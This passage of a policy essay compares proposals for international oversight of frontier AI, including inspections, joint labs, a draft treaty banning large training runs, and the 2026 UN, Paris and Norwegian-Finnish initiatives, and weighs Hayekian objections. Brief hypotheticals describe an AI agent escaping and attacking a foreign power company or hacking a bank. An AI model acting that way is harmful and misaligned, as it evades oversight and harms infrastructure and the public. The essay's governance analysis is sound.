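Negotiating all this could take a long time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that governments settled the IAEA's model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after founding the agency. It recommends a gradual approach, with data-centre inspections trialled fairly late and only at the largest sites. Governments would find this easier to accept. But if setting up inspections took as long as it did for the IAEA, and algorithms kept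 improving at the estimated rate, smaller sites might matter too by then.

### Building frontier AI together

States could also run an AI laboratory together. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics organisation whose members share the cost of particle accelerators. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes several versions. One would lend computing power to any large AI research project, another would work on public goods such as medicine and clean energy, and a third would study how to understand and control AI systems.

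Such a joint laboratory has no authority over private companies. It could reduce their influence by giving other researchers somewhere to work, and governments could ask its staff for independent advice. Ho and colleagues doubt whether a safety project would get enough access to the best models, and worry that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them.

The cost of frontier AI makes it hard for such a project to build its own leading model. CERN's annual budget is less than two billion Swiss francs, a fraction of what Anthropic now spends on compute in six months. A laboratory on CERN's scale could test other people's models or develop specialised ones, but it would probably fall behind if it competed with the largest companies.

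Some designs would solve that problem by forbidding competition. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single secure institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its member states would impose a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits among themselves, while companies could still build narrower systems. The proposal leaves open how states would agree to the moratorium or enforce it. MAGIC would also need inspectors to look for secret rival projects.

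Forethought's researchers suggest a different precedent, Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States and a group of mostly allied countries founded it in 1964, and each member's share of the votes depended on its investment. The United States began with 61%. Major decisions needed a share at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's, so the United States could block them but needed some of its partners to pass them.

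That formula could appeal to a leading country that wants allies' money and chips without giving up its veto. In return, the allies would have some say over the project's next step, and their staff in the laboratory could serve as the outside witnesses that a purely American project would lack. How much say they had would depend on the rules. If one small ally could supply the missing 12.5 points, the United States would have to persuade only that ally.

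### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. In 2023, Trager and colleagues used 10^24 as an example of where licensing might begin. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that threshold.

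People could keep using those models, but the draft would forbid training them further with more than 10^23 operations, with exceptions for activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in declared facilities, and each state would have 120 days to register them. A technical body would monitor the facilities and track new chips from the factory onward. If it couldn't verify what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off.

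The draft would also restrict research, because a limit on training compute weakens whenever someone finds a more efficient training method. Sixteen H100s would now take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. After two years of progress at the estimated rate, they could produce an equally capable model in less than three months. The authors call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limit effective. States would interview AI researchers, monitor some researchers' employment and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

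An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would supervise the technical body, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Both founding members would have to consent to a surprise inspection of a suspected site, so either could block one on its own territory. The draft relies on each country's intelligence agencies to compensate for this.

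States would respond to violations with measures such as sanctions, and could use sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. A member could attack a data centre on "credible evidence" of a forbidden project, and the council would review the attack afterwards. The other members would promise not to retaliate, but the draft also covers non-signatories, which would have made no such promise.

Whether such severe measures are reasonable depends mainly on how great the danger is. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and they argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. They also reject waiting for clearer warnings, because developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. A reader who thinks extinction is far less likely, or who expects smaller accidents to give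 enough warning, will probably find the measures too severe.

An important part of the draft is also out of date. It lets people keep using existing models because it assumes that those available in August 2025 could not do much to speed up AI research. Anthropic says its model Claude now writes most of the company's code. The authors warned that if AI could substantially automate its own development, a treaty would have to control the use of models as well as their training. That would require much more intrusive monitoring, because inspectors would have to know what people were asking the models to do.

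Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the will to sign their treaty now. They suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Many of those early steps would also suit an ordinary inspectorate, so governments could begin without deciding whether they wanted a ban.

### One company under four schemes

A Canadian company that wants to train a general-purpose model with 10^25 operations might rent 10,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together, the chips would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so training would take about 29 days.

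**Certification.** Before training starts, the company sends the Canadian regulator a description of its training method, data and hardware. The company and its data centre each need a licence. The regulator decides whether the project can go ahead, and the data centre must refuse to provide the chips if the company or the project has no licence. Once the model exists, the company or an outside tester evaluates it, and the regulator can still prevent its release.

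The international organisation normally plays no part in these decisions. If Canada approved a reckless project, auditors might discover this a year later and withdraw Canada's certificate. Canadian AI companies, including those that had followed every rule, would then lose customers abroad, but the project's model would already exist. The threat of losing the certificate could still make Canadian officials more careful before they approve a project.

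Under an **inspection** model, the Canadian government files a declaration with the international agency listing the data centre, the number and type of chips and, if the agreement requires it, the planned training run. The agency checks the declaration but doesn't issue licences, just as the IAEA doesn't decide whether a country may build a nuclear power plant. If inspectors find an undeclared run, they report it. Only Canada can stop the company directly, so other governments have to put pressure on Canada.

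Under this scheme, a short run could finish before inspectors arrive. If they make one surprise visit on a random day in every 90-day period, there is about a one-in-three chance that they visit during a 29-day run that fits within one period. They might find evidence afterwards in the chips' records, but to stop the run they would need continuous monitoring or a tip from someone inside.

**Joint project.** A CERN-type laboratory would have no authority over the company's plan, though the company might borrow its researchers or ask it to test the finished model. If the laboratory had a monopoly, Canada would have had to outlaw the training run when it joined, and the company could not apply for permission. The company's engineers could still take jobs at the laboratory and propose the experiment.

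The laboratory's board would then decide. Under Intelsat's original voting rule, if the board treated the experiment as a major decision, the United States could block it even if Canada and every other member supported it. If the board rejected the experiment, the company would have no other body to ask, whereas under certification it could at least try to persuade a regulator in another country.

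Under a prohibition, Canada must forbid the planned run because it is ten times the limit, unless the technical body grants an exception, which either the United States or China could veto. The company might reduce the run to 5 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the original. The same chips could finish that in about 35 hours, but approval would probably take much longer.

Canada would have to report the smaller run before it began and give the technical body supervised access to all the training code and data, far more than the regulator would see under certification. The company could use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors would visit the data centre, and training could not start until both had agreed in writing. If the model then showed worrying abilities, the technical body could order a pause.

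The company might instead run the smaller experiment in secret. If the council learned of it and both founding members agreed to an inspection, Canada would have 24 hours to open the site. If they agreed more than about 11 hours after the run started, it could be over before the inspectors got in.

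## Which governments and companies support such a body, and which refuse?

Governments would have to create a body to run any of these schemes before the scheme could apply to the Canadian company. By December 2026 they had created only a scientific panel. More than 30 states had asked for work on a stronger institution, and China had supported talks about one since 2023. The United States had rejected any global regulator.

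The American refusal matters more than a count of countries suggests. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. An inspectorate that every country except the United States joined would cover at most a quarter of that computing power. If China also stayed out, it would cover at most a tenth.

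### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel can't compel companies to do anything, so the vote suggests that American objections go beyond fear of inspectors or fines.

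The panel published its first assessment, a preliminary report, on 1 July 2026. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warns that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement doesn't indicate how likely such harm is. The panel's first comprehensive assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*.

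The preliminary report came out a few days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva. The General Assembly set up the dialogue to discuss cooperation and share good practice, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The dialogue can't adopt binding rules. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

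### What the Norwegian-Finnish call asks for

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of 21 September 2026, led by Norway and Finland, goes further by asking UN members to explore an institution that could verify compliance with standards. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at launch, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. France, the United Kingdom, Japan and India were not among the first signatories. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, as saying that 32 states and the Commission had signed by 20 November.

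Under the text that the President of Finland published, companies should also adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. The text names no authority to make the testing mandatory and sets no deadlines. A government that signs it could explore an institution for years and still vote against every design.

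Most of the signatories are middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier developer to rival the American and Chinese ones. They face the risks of frontier models without much say in how companies build them. An international institution would give them information and a vote. Some also have leverage. The Dutch government, for instance, could in theory stop ASML from selling its chipmaking machines to countries that refused inspections, but that would cost ASML a lot of money and start a serious dispute with the United States. Taiwan, where most leading-edge processors are made, isn't a UN member and could not easily join the institution through the UN.

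### What the signatories promised in Paris

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November is less demanding of international institutions but much more specific. French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, most by video. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the French presidency called the result the first declaration to combine company commitments in support of a coordinated international response to frontier risks.

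In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by the Government of the Netherlands, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to have a way of shutting down any model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. This could matter if a company keeps its most capable model to itself, since a rule limited to released products would not cover that model. The shutdown commitment does not cover copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded, because those are outside the developer's control.

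The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a developer could turn an evaluator away by saying the test was not appropriate.

Governments commit to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, but they only recognise the need for liability laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Governments, researchers and developers also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. If they did this consistently, a ministry in Kenya could compare tests of two American models without repeating them.

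The declaration leaves regulation to individual states. "Competent national authorities" set or recognise the safety standards that companies are to meet, and oversee the companies. This resembles the jurisdictional certification in the previous section, except that no international organisation checks the national authorities. The signatories promise only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents would help.

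*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacks force. One reason is that the text sets no shared limits on risk. If one developer shut a model down the first time it helped a tester break into a bank, and another waited until the tenth, both would have kept their promise to have a shutdown mechanism.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Early lists of the governments that signed differ. Stanciuc names six, while the Dutch government names nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. More signed later, and Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders by 23 November.

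Macron also argued that access to markets should depend on agreement to the principles. That would give the declaration some of the force it lacks, because few developers would want to lose their European customers. France couldn't impose the condition alone, though, since EU law largely decides which models companies may sell in the European market. The Commission's president had signed the Norwegian-Finnish call, but no official EU representative was on the list of participants in Paris, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The EU still has an interest in wider standards, because its AI Act already imposes duties on developers who sell in Europe, and similar rules elsewhere would weaken the complaint that Europe is handicapping itself.

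### What small and poor countries want

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models.

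Gill said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries could use it to build their own safety systems. The organisers did not plan a negotiated outcome. They also left military uses of AI out of the discussions, so the framework would probably not cover a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon. It is unclear what "oversight" would mean without regulation, but most likely independent experts would test models and publish their findings, and each government would decide how to respond.

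That would still help countries that can't test models themselves. Gill said high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer-security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Many developing countries depend on AI that they can't build, inspect or adapt, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). Models can be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles than in English, so a test in California may miss problems that a user in Barbados would encounter.

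Many of these countries want more AI as well as safer AI. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Guterres has proposed a global fund for building AI skills and institutions, and a UN-supported network already has 27 training and research centres, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, called for investment in local infrastructure and data, and warned that inequality will grow if only a few wealthy regions can develop and govern AI, as TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* reports.

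These aims could conflict with some of the proposed bodies. If a certifier restricted chip sales to any country without a capable regulator, it would affect the poorest countries first because they have the fewest officials. A government in West Africa might vote for an oversight body that provided chips and training, but against one that only carried out inspections. Rich supporters of oversight may have to fund a body that provides both chips and training to win a majority at the UN.

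Mottley also said yes when an interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wants it to be a condition of sale. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a developer could decline to sell there on those terms. Declining would be much harder if 50 countries asked for the same clause, which is a good reason for small states to negotiate together. Even then, cutting off access within Barbados would not stop an agent on a server in Virginia from hacking a Barbadian bank, a scenario the interviewer also raised.

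### Why the United States refuses

President Trump rejected global control of AI in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, told the Security Council that the United States would accept no "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to MeriTalk. The administration now uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. The United States had already rejected a legally binding global oversight body a year earlier, according to Fast Company (2025).

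Kratsios gave sovereignty and accountability as reasons. He said the American people's representatives would legislate for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people. This is a serious argument, because voters who dislike a national law can remove the politicians who passed it but can't vote out the director of an international agency. His case would be more convincing if the administration had asked Congress for a frontier AI law before it acted in June 2026. Instead, officials used export controls to suspend Anthropic's models, and the later White House Accord is voluntary.

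Domestic accountability also works only for people who can vote in the country that builds the models. If a badly tested American model causes a blackout in Portugal, the Portuguese cannot vote out the American government. Kratsios would presumably answer that Portugal may regulate what companies sell there. Mottley's kill switch fits that principle rather well, although the administration might object if many countries adopted it.

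Kratsios also told the Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand," according to IPS Journal. Guterres had said nearly the same thing in July when he presented the scientific panel's report, but he saw poor understanding as a reason to have the panel. Kratsios used it to argue against governing too early, but the United States had also voted against appointing the panel.

The administration's other reason is growth. On 25 June officials presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chips and other AI supplies. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. He proposed "innovation sovereignty", meaning that countries should aim to contribute to new technology and specialise as trusted partners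 rather than try to build the whole supply chain at home. The next section considers whether oversight would slow innovation.

Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said that more than 20 countries supported the initiative, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). These countries stand to gain investment and a place in the American supply chain. Some countries that support American technology also support oversight. Australia and Singapore, for example, joined Pax Silica and later signed the Norwegian-Finnish call. Gold (2026) argues in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the White House and its allies are isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules.

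The United States would also have the most to lose from inspections, because it has the most to inspect. Trump told the General Assembly that his country leads China "by a lot" and that whoever wins in superintelligence "wins". A government that believes this will see an equal limit on both countries as a bad deal. But the United States can't ask inspectors to check Chinese data centres while it rejects inspectors in its own.

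American officials have kept attending the meetings. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, took part in the Paris discussions, and the UN expected a senior American diplomat in Bridgetown. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States also joined China and 84 other countries in a declaration on "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. The declaration contained no concrete commitment to regulate, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*.

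### China's proposals and its talks with the United States

China has supported a role for the UN for longer than most of the governments that signed in September. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 backed talks within the UN about an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai. Landau dismissed both approaches in June 2026, saying "we must dispel the myth" of global AI governance developing in such organisations.

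China would gain from either a UN body or a Shanghai organisation. Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, where China can often win support from developing countries, and a Shanghai organisation would let China help set standards from the start. China's 2023 initiative criticised countries that disrupt the AI supply chain through coercive measures. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so a body that adopted this position could put pressure on Washington to relax the restrictions.

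China's support for an institution does not mean it would accept inspectors in its data centres. It did not sign the Paris declaration and was not among the first signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish call. Its 2023 initiative emphasises respect for national sovereignty, which is also one of Kratsios's main arguments. The Chinese and US governments may disagree about the UN but agree that foreigners should not examine their best models.

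The United States and China have started to talk to each other directly about AI. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Such an incident channel could be useful even without a new institution. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick call might persuade the Chinese government that it was an accident.

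The dialogue might eventually grow into something stronger, because an agreement between these two countries would cover 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. But other countries might then have to accept rules they had no part in writing. A two-country agreement would let a small group of powerful actors monopolise the governance of AI, which Guterres has argued must not happen.

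### What the companies want

OpenAI supports a global body that the United States would lead and China would join. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the body would work on safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. OpenAI suggested something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence as early as 2023, before the incidents of 2026.

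OpenAI could benefit from the proposal. One set of tests would cost it less than 30 different ones, and Chinese rivals would have to follow the same rules. American leadership would leave the most influence with a government that OpenAI already knows how to lobby. Smaller developers would find the paperwork harder to afford than OpenAI would. These benefits are a reason not to let OpenAI write the rules, though they don't make the proposal a bad one.

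Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the dangers worse, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to take the first step without waiting for others.

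The later steps depend on other people for good reason. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to compute, and a company that slowed down alone could lose the customers it needs to pay for it. If the leading developers privately agreed to slow down, competition authorities might treat them as a cartel. Government involvement would reduce both problems. But it would also protect whichever company was ahead when the slowdown began, so a rival could reasonably suspect the leader's motives.

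Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council on 23 September. A former chief of staff at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, complained in IPS Journal that Bengio was the only speaker from outside industry and government. She also criticised the meeting for leaving out AI's effects on jobs and inequality. That omission was partly due to the choice of forum, since the Council deals with peace and security. Several members said it should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies.

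Altman and Elon Musk also called for slower development in September, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favoured continued investment and fast development, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Opposing a slowdown is a narrower position than opposing every international body, and both companies signed the White House Accord. But both also have business reasons to resist oversight. A limit on training compute would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, and an inspectorate might require it to build monitoring into them. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, a practice that a strict licensing regime could forbid.

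Companies that publish model weights can accept some kinds of declaration. Mistral and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, signed one in Paris. Its signatories acknowledge the danger that users will strip out a model's safeguards, but they also ask governments and companies to preserve the benefits of open-weight development. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", and that it needed to spread faster in the global South. Microsoft sells cloud computing there, so it would gain from that faster spread and perhaps lose a little from greater caution.

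### What is legally binding?

None of the 2026 declarations is a treaty. A government that ignored the Norwegian-Finnish call would face embarrassment but no court case. So would a developer that broke its Paris commitments, unless national law already required what it had promised.

The closest thing to a general AI treaty is a framework convention that covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. Signatories must also ratify the treaty to be bound by it. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it had not met that threshold by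 early 2026.

Even in force, the convention would do little to control frontier training. Its parties must make sure that public authorities use AI in line with human rights and democracy, but have more freedom in how they deal with private companies. It exempts national-security activities. Each country supervises itself and reports to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors and can't stop a company from training a model.

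The European Union's AI Act is now binding, as are national and state laws such as California's. No UN body has powers over developers comparable to the European Commission's. If Norway suspected that an American laboratory was training something dangerous, it could raise the matter with Washington or at the UN, but no international inspector could inspect the laboratory.

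## Would a transnational body curb experimentation?

American officials who ask governments to treat AI as an opportunity are repeating an old argument about technology. Nobody knows in advance which uses of AI will prove most valuable, or which laws would make it safer without too many drawbacks. People find out by trying many things and keeping what works. A body with authority over every country could stop this experimentation everywhere at once, and no country would remain outside its authority for the others to learn from.

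The objection has four premises:

- People discover good AI systems and good rules mainly by trial, because they can't work them out beforehand.
- The knowledge needed to choose the right trials is scattered among millions of people, and a central body can't collect it in time.
- A transnational body would reduce the number of trials or make them more alike.
- The lost discoveries would be worth more than the harm the body prevented.

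Few supporters of oversight deny that people learn by experimenting. The rest of the objection needs separate answers for experiments with AI systems and experiments with rules.

### Freedom to try without permission

Thierer (2023) argues in detail against a worldwide AI authority in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank. He wants the default for AI to be permissionless innovation rather than the precautionary principle, under which a regulator has to approve a technology before anyone may use it. Some legal scholars have proposed a version of the precautionary principle for AI that would require developers to show that a system is harmless before they deploy it.

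That requirement can be circular. A teacher in Ghana who wants to try a model as a reading tutor would need evidence that it is safe for her pupils, and the best evidence would come from trying it. If she gives up, nobody notices the loss. Thierer lists other hidden harms of refusing permission, including higher prices, slower growth and fewer jobs. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock summarise his position as one in which permissionless innovation still has the government enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself with "soft law", meaning informal standards and agreements.

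Thierer thinks international control would be especially hard to confine to dangerous work. A robotic suit could make a soldier stronger or help a paralysed person walk, and the basic science is largely the same for both. Inspectors who wanted to stop only the harmful version would have to follow the research closely enough to judge all its possible uses. Scientists might drop useful projects for fear of losing trade secrets to those inspectors.

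He also expects developers to move to whichever country treats them best. This is in tension with the fear that a global authority would stifle invention, since people who can escape the rules can carry on experimenting. The rules could still both stifle invention and drive developers abroad if honest researchers obeyed and reckless ones moved. But some developers can move much more easily than others. A programmer with a laptop can leave in a day, but a company that needs a hundred thousand chips has to find another country with the power stations and data centres to run them.

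Companies as well as governments can withhold permission to experiment, though defenders of permissionless innovation tend to think only of governments. In a presentation at the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2025) criticised decades of American deference to permissionless innovation and pointed to the dominance of three companies in compute. A start-up that is legally free to experiment may still need one of those companies to rent it chips and a rival developer to sell it access to a model.

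Thierer's position is hardest to defend where a single mistake could leave no chance to correct it. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that "our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error". Thierer answers that this does not make precaution the right default for everything, and that Bostrom also considers a worldwide halt to invention unrealistic. Yet Thierer accepts that some precautionary rules may be necessary for lethal autonomous weapons, because the danger is tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. The two therefore disagree less about the principle of precaution than about how much of AI it should cover.

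### What a central body cannot know

The argument about scattered knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which attacked central economic planning. Hayek's examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty cargo ships. The shipper knows which ship has room this week, but it would have sailed by the time a planning office gathered that information. Prices solve part of the problem. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, though few of them know what caused the shortage.

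A body that licenses AI has no price signal to show what users would have gained from a model it refuses to approve. Hayek also warned that central statistics lump together things that differ in important ways. A threshold based only on training compute does this, because it treats a weather-forecasting model and a code-writing model alike if they took the same number of operations to train.

But Hayek granted that a group of well-chosen experts may hold the best available scientific knowledge, though someone still has to choose them. His argument is therefore strong against a world body that approves uses of AI, because whether a clinic in Nairobi should use AI to schedule its patients depends on the clinic. It is much weaker against a body that tests the most capable models for a few dangerous abilities, because whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus depends mostly on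 biology and computer science.

Some critics apply the argument to every regulator. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* concludes that neither Washington nor the American states can regulate AI effectively. If so, a transnational body would have the same defect, and critics need another reason to think it would be worse than national regulators. Distance is one reason, since officials in Geneva would know less about the Nairobi clinic than officials in Kenya do. Public consultation can help. The Yale Journal on Regulation describes how American agencies invite comments on draft rules partly to collect knowledge they could not assemble themselves. An international body could do the same, but people cannot comment on products that nobody has thought of yet.

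AI itself may weaken Hayek's argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and two of its branches. They use λ for the factor by which the return on a manager's effort rises when headquarters directs both branches' assets together. A second number, α, is the fraction of that return, before the coordination bonus, that the manager would still get without headquarters. Central ownership does better whenever

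λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, for example, coordination has to raise the return by more than 60% to guarantee that result. When the manager can't pass on local knowledge, the advantage of coordination disappears and the manager should own the café. AI can restore the advantage by turning much of that knowledge into data that headquarters can copy. A shopkeeper may once have known best which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn this from sales records.

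This result is about companies and only partly applies to regulators. Walmart owns its sales records, but an international body would have to get its data from developers with reasons to hide things. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Artificial Regulation* suggests that AI could help officials predict whether a rule will work. Acemoglu (2023) offers a deeper defense of Hayek, who was concerned with how an economy adapts to change and creates new information. A more powerful computer does not solve that problem by processing existing information faster. Experiments create new information, so a regulator that forbids one can't find its result in existing data.

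In a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek called for an international authority that could stop states from harming their neighbours but could not tell them how to use their resources. Its powers would be mainly negative, and strict laws would limit them. He also thought a smaller League of Nations with more power might have kept the peace better than one that tried to include everybody. *The International Road to Serfdom* (2017), published by FEE, an American libertarian foundation, presents the same chapter as a warning about the abuses of a single global authority.

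The text supports both readings. An inspectorate that stopped one country from endangering the rest would resemble the authority Hayek wanted, while a joint project that decided how the world used its AI chips would resemble the one he feared. He might also have disliked jurisdictional certification, because it relies on members refusing to trade with uncertified countries, and he wanted the authority above all to reject such restrictions.

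### Regulators who copy each other

Countries can try different rules only if they are willing to differ from one another, and the economist Robin Hanson doubts that they are. In his 2020 Overcoming Bias post *The World Forager Elite*, he asks why overregulation in the United States should kill a technology worldwide. If America gave up flying cars or cheap nuclear power, some other countries should have seized the opportunity.

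Hanson argues that educated elites around the world talk to each other and reach a consensus, which regulators then follow. Officials who deviate and fail get much more blame than those who fail while copying everyone else. Hanson compares this to a band of hunter-gatherers who gossip about a problem until they agree, after which anyone who holds out loses status. Policy therefore changes a good deal over time as fashions change, but differs little between countries at any given moment. He concludes that the world tries far too few alternatives.

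Hanson's examples vary in quality. He says nearly every country copied a bad American decision to put radio frequencies under government control, and that few defied the consensus against human cloning. He also complains that governments everywhere rejected Covid trials that deliberately infect volunteers, but Britain approved one in early 2021, after he wrote. Sweden never imposed the kind of general lockdown that its neighbours did. Countries may also copy a rule because it works. One reader of his post replied that aviation regulators could be converging on good practice, as crash investigators learn from each other.

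AI law does not yet fit Hanson's description well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* describes 2025 as the year the debate moved from hopes of a common approach to the reality of divergent rules. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation also finds several distinct national models. Still, there are signs of copying. The European Union and California set different thresholds, but both counted training compute, although it is a poor proxy for what a model can do. This may be because, as a colleague of Hanson's commented, only a few countries can pursue a technology in its early years, so they write the first standards, and cautious regulators elsewhere hesitate to defy them later.

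If his theory is right and officials already copy each other without a global regulator, creating one would reduce policy variety less than its critics suppose. It could still make things worse, because a treaty may prevent a country from dropping a policy that it could otherwise abandon the next year.

### An illustration with ten tries

A model with invented numbers illustrates how much countries could lose by copying each other's AI policies. Suppose the quality of possible policies has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds score between −1 and 1. Ten countries each try one policy, then all adopt the best. If they choose independently, the best policy scores 1.54 on average, which is better than about 94% of possible policies.

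Now suppose the ten tries have a correlation of 0.9, because most of what goes into them comes from the same advisers. Only a tenth of the variance is left to distinguish one country's policy from another's, so the differences between them have a standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32. The winner's average score falls to

1.54 × 0.32 ≈ 0.49

Assuming a correlation of 0.9, ten countries running ten policies still lose two-thirds of the benefit of experimentation. Hanson gives no figure for the real correlation.

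The calculation also assumes that everyone can tell which policy did best. If errors in measuring the results vary as much as the quality of the policies, the score with independent choices falls from 1.54 to about 1.09. With correlated choices it falls from 0.49 to about 0.15, because measurement errors easily hide small differences between policies. Governments rarely measure how well their AI rules work, so a body that only collected and compared results could make experiments with rules more valuable.

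The example so far assumes that a bad policy does no harm, because the countries just drop it. Suppose instead that each try carries a 1% chance of irreversible harm to everyone, including people in the other nine countries. The chance that at least one of ten tries causes such harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, compared with 1% for a single try.

Whether the extra risk is worth taking depends on how bad the harm is, counted in the same units as quality. Ten independent tries add 1.54 to the average score and 8.6 percentage points to the risk. They are the better choice if the harm costs less than 1.54 ÷ 0.086, or about 18. The limit changes greatly with the chance of harm:

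| Chance of harm in each try | Chance that all ten pass safely | Ten tries beat one if the harm costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 172 |
| 1% | 90% | 18 |
| 10% | 35% | 2.8 |

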